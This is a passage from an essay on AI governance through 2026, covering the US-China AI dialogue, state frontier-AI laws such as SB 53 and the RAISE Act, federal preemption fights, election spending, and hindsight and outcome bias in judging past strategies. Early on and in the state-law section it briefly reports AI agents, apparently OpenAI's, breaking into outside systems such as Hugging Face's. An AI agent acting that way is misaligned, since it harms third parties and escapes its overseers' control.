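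On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. By early December no one had publicly confirmed that the session had taken place.

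Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems (volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the Czech article raises.

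The incident channel has similar gaps. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The best argument for having a channel, also in that article, comes from Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if runaway agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A phone line would help only if someone on the calling side already knew what the agents had done, and OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

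### Summits or bilateral diplomacy

The September agreement came more from bilateral diplomacy than from the summits. Finance and trade officials led the talks, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* credits Bessent's meetings with He for creating the dialogue. The American government had spent the year opposing the UN panel and rejecting global governance. VOA reports that Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. He discussed limits with Xi on the same trip. He seems to object less to talking about limits than to institutions that might impose them.

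The agreement was only partly "crisis diplomacy". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. AI agents had caused alarm by September 2026 but had not set off a confrontation between the United States and China. Negotiators were already meeting about tariffs, and the attacks gave them an urgent subject to add.

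The multilateral work may still have contributed. At Bletchley, China signed a warning about catastrophic harm, and Biden and Xi agreed to their talks soon afterwards. Bessent proposed comparing tests before release, which the safety institutes had been doing since 2024. Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, such as those Brookings and Tsinghua University began in 2019, had also made the subject familiar. There is no public sign, however, that any of these people or texts affected the September negotiations. Dafoe's expectation that early blueprints would fail has not really been tested, because the two governments have not yet negotiated anything detailed enough to need a blueprint.

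China does not treat the dialogue as a substitute for wider institutions. A foreign ministry spokesman, asked in September whether it would be enough for global governance, said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position suits China, which has more support in the General Assembly than in a network made up mostly of American allies. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

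Running the dialogue through trade talks let it start quickly, but may also make it easy to lose if trade relations worsen. The ministry that leads it for the United States also helped write the November rule on rented chips, according to Mint. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and that each was accusing the other of unfair restrictions in early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

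## State legislatures and party politics in the United States

By December 2026 Trump had discussed AI with Xi Jinping, but Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's was due to apply a year later. Almost none of the people who planned for AI governance between 2018 and 2021 had prepared for states to legislate before Congress.

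### The states in the early texts

80,000 Hours directed its readers toward careers in Washington. Even in the July 2023 version of its career guide, it expected the most influential roles to be senior posts in the federal government and Congress. It listed 16 congressional committees worth working for, followed by federal agencies. Its estimate that the field had room for hundreds of people relied on the same assumption about senior federal posts. It wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI and gave each recruit about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post, which works out to about 200 recruits.

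In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe discussed public opinion and regulation in a single paragraph. He pointed out that public opinion had led to bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, and he asked whether regulating AI companies could become "a new target of political campaigns". He did not mention state legislatures. He also thought questions of domestic politics mattered less if human-level AI was less than ten years away.

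In one early state initiative, California's legislature endorsed the 23 principles from the Asilomar conference on 30 August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Kevin Kiley, a Republican, introduced the resolution, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists 52 Democrats and 20 Republicans among its sponsors. A later analysis by the California State Assembly records that the resolution passed its committee unanimously. The resolution bound no company, so its sponsors had nothing to lose by supporting it, but it showed that politicians of both parties in the country's most populous state would endorse a text about advanced AI. A California legislator first proposed binding rules for frontier models five years later.

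### The forecast of 2022

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung raised the possibility of a "California Effect", in which Californian rules on AI affect federal ones. They thought the most likely route to federal regulation ran through the states, in three steps:

- A state such as California adopts rules inspired by the EU's.
- Companies across the country follow those rules more widely, because the rules now cover a larger market.
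- A similar federal law becomes more likely, because companies that already comply want their rivals to bear the same costs, and politicians want to see their own state's rules copied.

They added that the process could fail if the states' laws were inconsistent with one another.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By then AI safety groups were active in state politics, and the bill's official sponsors included Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom,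 also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom asked researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to recommend something better. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics sceptical of AI regulation, reviewed their draft report in 2025 and called it a step back from the "more panicky approaches" of 2023. But the group rejected the draft's main argument, that governments should act before the evidence of harm is complete. The draft had cited the early internet as a missed chance to build in security. The group answered that nobody in 1975 could have known what a global network would need, and that early controls would have produced clumsy technology and protected the telephone companies. This is a good objection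 to laws that dictate how engineers must build something, but it has less force against disclosure requirements, because legislators can demand information without knowing what will go wrong.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores had got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025, in a version that still banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of it with California's approach.

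| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Hold back unreasonably dangerous models, be able to shut models down, undergo yearly audits, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; largest fines tied to the cost of training | None (vetoed) |
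| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 1 January 2027 |
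| Utah HB 286 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year | Publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | Whistleblowers could sue | None (failed) |

All four texts use the threshold from Biden's executive order. New York's 72-hour deadline comes from SB 1047. SB 53 introduced the $500 million revenue test that Utah's bill later used. SB 53 also defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A federal draft of June 2026 reused the phrase and both numbers. The ban on releasing a dangerous model disappeared after the veto and the New York amendments. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three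 states' approach as one "coordinated template".

SB 53 leaves each large developer to choose its own limits on how dangerous a model may be. The developer publishes those limits and risks a fine if it breaks them. It can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is the kind of change the law permits. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it might not cover agents that break into another company's servers and hurt nobody.

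### The first two steps

As forecast, states passed laws first, but their frontier AI laws draw little on the EU's. Their compute threshold is ten times higher, and the safety frameworks they require began as company policies. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was much closer to the European model. It dealt with discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is critical of such laws, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* discussed how closely bills of this type resembled the EU's act and whether the resemblance was intentional.

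Colorado's law, the state law that most resembled Europe's, was replaced before it could be tested. Legislators postponed it, then Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops most of the original's content and mainly requires companies to give notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the suits by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

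The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. That is plausible for publication, since one safety framework on a website can serve all 50 states. But it is only a prediction, and the largest developers had already promised to publish frameworks. No company is publicly known to have changed or delayed a model because of a state law.

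### The fight over preemption

The third step partly happened. Companies did ask for a federal law, but many mainly wanted one that would preempt, or override, state laws.

The best argument against leaving AI policy to the states starts from the California Effect. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones impose their rules on everybody, and that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". The complaint has some merit, because a voter in Ohio has no say over who sits in California's legislature.

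The industry's economic argument is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

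Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the day before and, once the measure was clearly lost, even its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. The defeat fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) finding from earlier disputes that Congress does not usually override state laws without a federal replacement. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

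Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC disputed the commission's authority too.

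The administration had more success with direct pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill". Republican representative Doug Fiefia's bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The same approach failed against Democrats. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

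Congress returned to the subject on 4 June 2026 with a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards. This is close to what Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted, since members of Congress were copying text that the states had tested. But safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", and 203 state lawmakers from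 42 states signed a letter against blocking state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would cover only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, and it would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their rules on the use of AI and on protecting minors.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced the federal ceiling with a floor. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as California does, a ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in force and impose the 15-day limit on states with no rule. A floor is harder to apply to a state that requires strict audits but allows 30 days for a report, because its law is stronger than the federal one in one respect and weaker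 in another. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would please the states but give companies much less reason to support the bill, because they could still face 50 sets of rules. The Carnegie Endowment thinks federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation and industry can agree on a compromise, and preemption of state laws was the main thing supporters had to offer. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

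### Money in the 2026 elections

The field had tried electoral politics once before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, the former CSET researcher, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon even though a political action committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. By 2026 two much larger networks were competing over AI regulation. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, led one of them, Public First.

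| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still uncalled |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which reports for comparison that Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections and the cryptocurrency industry's committee spent $166 million.

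Leading the Future had a far higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. For example, a committee that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had a 50 per cent chance would expect 42 wins, 38 from the first group and four from the second, even if its advertisements changed no votes. A committee that takes on hard races may change more results and still have a worse record. Measuring influence would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money, which nobody knows.

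The general election in November is an especially poor test. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by then, after fighting each other in the primaries. A strong national swing to the Democrats decided many of the races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost in that swing despite more than $4 million in support from a committee linked to Leading the Future.

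The June congressional primary that Bores lost in Manhattan is better evidence, because AI regulation was the reason for the spending on both sides. Leading the Future spent $8 million helping to defeat him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. A legislator who wrote a state AI law can therefore lose even with more of this money behind him. But the result doesn't establish that the smaller sum was more effective, because voters in a congressional primary also consider other issues.

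Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman, the company's president, backed out of a planned $25 million donation. He had already given the same amount that year. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Electing a candidate does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But a group that mostly wants to stop legislation needs less from the politicians it backs. Forty-one US senators can block most bills, and access to a few senators may be enough to weaken a bill.

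Wiener's victory may matter more than the totals. He won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, also won a House seat. Public First supported both men. The 2022 forecast assumed that politicians would want federal law to reflect their own state's rules, and from January two politicians who wrote such rules will be able to propose that in Congress.

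### Whether AI became a partisan subject

Funders who put research before advocacy had feared, among other things, that early campaigning would turn AI safety into a party issue. Votes on state bills give little support to that fear. California's Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and New York's passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1. Democratic governors made some of the most damaging decisions for state AI laws: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul amended the RAISE Act, and Polis rewrote Colorado's AI law.

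Voters did not divide by party either. In the Pew survey of June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Republicans in the states often disagreed with Trump's position. Four months after the White House letter, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, though voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI. In Washington, three Republicans and three Democrats released the June draft together, and a bipartisan group in the House has since formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

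The national campaign was more partisan. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Much of the anger concerned data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict, and safety campaigners had little to do with that. The parties moved apart mainly because Trump sided with an unpopular industry and Democrats saw an advantage in opposing it. Research funders could not have prevented the split through years of restraint, and their restraint left them with fewer Republican allies than they might have recruited earlier.

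Votes in the new Congress will show how deep the division goes. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans there. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they will need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

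Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a 1 December discussion between Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Fiefia opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI", but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He plans to bring his own bill back to Utah's legislature in the coming session.

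## How far hindsight can settle credit and blame

Nobody in the field is known to have predicted in 2020 the combination of a chatbot that frightened senators, a president who revoked his predecessor's order and states that legislated before Congress. In December 2026, two biases can distort judgements about whether someone should have prepared for it. Hindsight bias makes whatever happened look more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to grade a decision by its result.

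### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating the outcome. Each of the four was given a different outcome, so three of them read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

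Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the result, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess what uninformed students had said, the gap was 8.7 points. Knowing the result also changed which facts students considered important. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp setbacks than those who thought the British had lost.

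That effect can mislead anyone rereading the field's early papers. Cihon's 2019 paper sketched two standards, one that resembles companies' safety frameworks and one for measuring AI capabilities worldwide, and today's reader will notice the first more readily. By Green-Lowe's timetable, campaigners should have started in early 2020, but nobody knew then that 2023 was the year to aim for.

Later experiments give different estimates of the bias's size. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The third attempt also failed, but its subject and wording are so close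 to the Brazilian study's that the two may describe the same participants.

People may also be better at correcting for hindsight bias than Fischhoff thought. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the result initially put its probability at 58.85 per cent on average. When the experimenters told them to judge from foresight, they lowered it to 49.22 per cent, close to the usual foresight estimate.

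What a strategist wrote in 2019 is better evidence of what they expected than what they recall in 2026, because memory seems less reliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also found that people's memories of their expectations moved towards the result, even though they rated events as less foreseeable afterwards than before. Muehlhauser's published guess about when the most important decisions would come is therefore better evidence than anyone's memory of having expected ChatGPT.

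### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 American students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but killed 8 per cent of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

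Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but those seven had still rated the successes higher.

Students judging a doctor's decision might suspect that the doctor knew more than the case described, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won. People can likewise judge a funder harshly for turning down a project that later succeeded.

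In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most thought the outcome should count. Only 44 thought it probably or definitely should not, and they too rated the successes higher.

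Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it knows less than the decision-maker did. Outsiders don't know everything Open Philanthropy's staff knew about OpenAI in 2017, so OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence about the staff's judgement, though that conduct also depended on events nobody could have foreseen.

Critics can rely less on a decision's outcome when they have a record of how it was made. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman, for example, had not foreseen the employees' revolt. They should have found out how the employees would react. A critic could have identified that mistake before the weekend was over, and it would still have been a mistake if Altman had left quietly.

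### Why influence is hard to trace

A sensible decision may still have no effect. In 2023, ChatGPT, public warnings, companies' promises and hearings in Congress all pushed the White House in the same direction, and the result might have been the same if any one of them had been missing. Much of the persuasion also happened in private, which makes its effect harder to judge.

The people who know most have reasons to distort what they report. Matheny described RAND's part in Biden's executive order to his own staff, and had reason to make their work sound important. RAND's spokesperson, facing critical press coverage, had reason to play it down, and Senator Cruz, who wanted to discredit the order, had reason to exaggerate it. An account is most believable when it goes against the speaker's interest, so RAND's modest admission to the press is firmer evidence than Matheny's larger claim, although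 it establishes less.

Political scientists have tried to measure lobbying success without relying on such accounts. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues drew lobbyists at random from federal records and asked each about an issue they had recently worked on, which produced a sample of 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten of the issues during those four years, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. A side's money and staff were only weakly related to whether it won, while defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

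Counting policy wins may understate a rich group's influence, because existing policy already reflects the balance of power from earlier contests, and the group has usually won much of what it wants before the count begins. Studying only famous campaigns, rather than a random sample, also makes victories look more common than they are. The ten strategies of 2018–2021 are not a random sample either, since they were prominent enough for someone to write them down.

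By this standard, Congress's failure to pass a law on frontier AI by December 2026 was an ordinary result and gives little reason to fault the people who asked for one. It also gives some reason to doubt that a few more lobbyists in 2023 would have produced a law. However, the study compared groups that were already active on an issue, so it is less informative about cases where one side has almost nobody lobbying for it, which was Green-Lowe's complaint.

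### An expected outcome is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should change a grader's mind. Suppose that in 2022 a grader gives a 50 per cent chance that placing experts in government works, in the sense that it makes government action on advanced AI more likely. If it works, the grader puts the chance of action after a shock like ChatGPT at 80 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60 per cent, because the shock alone would move many officials. These numbers are invented. The government then acts, and the grader's new estimate is:

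(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.57

The strategy got the result its supporters wanted, but this should raise confidence in it only from 50 to 57 per cent. If the government had done nothing, confidence should have fallen to 33 per cent, a larger change. Raising confidence from 50 to more than 90 per cent would take eight independent successes of this kind, and the ten strategies were not independent.

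People who disagree about credit mostly disagree about the 60 per cent chance that the government would have acted without the experts. A grader who puts that chance at only 20 per cent should raise the estimate of the experts' influence to 80 per cent after the same event.

### Process tracing

Better evidence can come from inside the case, through process tracing, which means checking each step between a supposed cause and its effect. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), named four tests that such evidence can provide.

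- **Straw in the wind**: he had a motive. This counts slightly against him, but many innocent people had one too, and a killer may have no obvious motive.
- **Hoop**: he was in town that night. If he wasn't, he is innocent. If he was, so were thousands of others.
- **Smoking gun**: a witness found him holding the weapon moments later. This nearly convicts him, but its absence hardly helps him, because most killers don't wait to be found.
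- **Doubly decisive**: a camera recorded the killer's face clearly. The recording either convicts him or clears him.

With invented probabilities and a starting estimate of 50 per cent, Bayes' rule gives each test a different force:

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
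| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The first row uses the numbers from the government example, so an outcome that was likely anyway is only weak evidence about credit or blame.

### The tests applied to the reporting rule

Consider the claim that, without prepared experts from CSET and RAND, Biden's order would not have made developers report their largest training runs.

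The shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations and Buchanan's earlier job at CSET both fit the claim, but they are weak evidence for it, since neither would be surprising if the claim were false. Other drafters could have chosen the same round number.

If experts supplied the idea of compulsory reporting, they must have proposed it before the White House settled the order's text, and they must have had a way to reach the people writing it. Matheny testified to the Senate six months before the order, and he had worked in the same White House. The claim therefore passes this hoop test, meaning that it is not ruled out. The case that the field's early research supplied the idea is much weaker, because GovAI's 2021 review of the government's powers did not mention compulsory reporting.

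A dated RAND draft containing the words of the reporting rule would be conclusive evidence that the rule came from RAND. Politico's report of RAND drafts is close to conclusive for the weaker claim that RAND influenced the order's section on safety, but nobody has published the drafts. The report doesn't establish who first proposed the reporting rule inside the White House.

The decisive evidence would be internal records showing whether officials had planned compulsory reporting before they heard from RAND. The public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, five years after he left office, but he can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years, until January 2037.

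The rival explanation, that officials would have written the rule anyway, passes its own hoop test. It requires that someone in government already knew the Defense Production Act allowed the collection of information, and the Commerce Department had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. The companies' July promise to share information about risks also made a legal duty an obvious next step. The public evidence therefore leaves open whether the rule depended on RAND.

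### The comparison with China

China gives a rough idea of what governments do without the AI governance field, because its officials regulated AI early and with little input from it. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic images and sound in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023, all before Biden's executive order. The first set also made providers register algorithms that could sway public opinion, so a government was requiring AI companies to report to it before ChatGPT was released.

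This is a reason to think that the United States would also have adopted some regulation of AI. In the Bayesian example, it supports a probability of 60 per cent or more that the government would have acted without the experts, which reduces the credit they can claim for the existence of a rule.

The comparison with China is much weaker evidence about the content of the rule. The Chinese regulations of those years dealt mainly with what AI systems were allowed to present to the public. They set no compute threshold and did not focus on help with making weapons. A grader might put the chance of a duty to report large training runs and tests for dangerous capabilities at 30 per cent with the experts' influence and 10 per cent without it. The order would then raise the estimated probability that the experts had influence from 50 to 75 per cent. But a grader who picks out the distinctive details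 after reading the order will always find some, so this calculation is fair only if the experts asked for those details beforehand, as they did here in public testimony.

China is also a poor stand-in for the United States. Its government routinely controls public information and does not need a majority in a divided Congress. Its officials also had access to outside ideas, and by 2023 they could read about the tests that American companies ran on their models. They had worries of their own, too. In 2019 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves in a white paper.

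A comparison within the United States avoids some of these differences. In October 2022 the Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and similar harms but had no section on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Biden's executive order a year later had one. RAND's proposals came between the two documents, but so did ChatGPT and the statement on extinction, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

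### What the field's members said in advance

Surveys taken before the outcomes avoid the problem of faulty memory. The best-timed one is *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* by Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the group wrote to 229 people who seemed knowledgeable about AI governance and received 107 responses. The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, what overall plan they had for managing advanced AI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they expected transformative AI.

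The survey's timing was ideal, but the answers make poor predictions. Someone who favours funding a goal has not predicted that anyone will achieve it, so later events cannot prove the answer wrong. The questions about catastrophe and transformative AI did ask for forecasts, but those forecasts have not been resolved. Rethink Priorities also put the results in a separate folder and set conditions on sharing them, which limits their use for publicly judging who was right.

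One member of the survey team later said that ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed had changed the field's work so much that readers might notice "odd omissions". This is useful evidence about foresight, because more than a hundred informed people had worked through the list of 53 goals, and within months one of its compilers thought it looked dated.

GovAI ran another survey in spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before Biden's order. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, which gives a funder little help in choosing among them. These answers were also recommendations rather than forecasts.

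They can still serve as an agenda to check against events. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit them. The EU now requires such tests by law, and they are common in companies' safety frameworks. Audits have made less progress. California left them out of the law it finally passed, and the White House accord lets companies keep the results private. Schuett and colleagues had found almost no disagreement about either practice, so nothing in their survey suggested that companies would accept the tests much more readily than the audits.

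A survey that could be scored would have asked each person for the probability that a federal law would require reports on large training runs by the end of 2026, both if funders paid for experts in Washington and if they did not. Applying Bayes' rule requires both probabilities, and a grader who already knows what happened cannot reliably reconstruct either.
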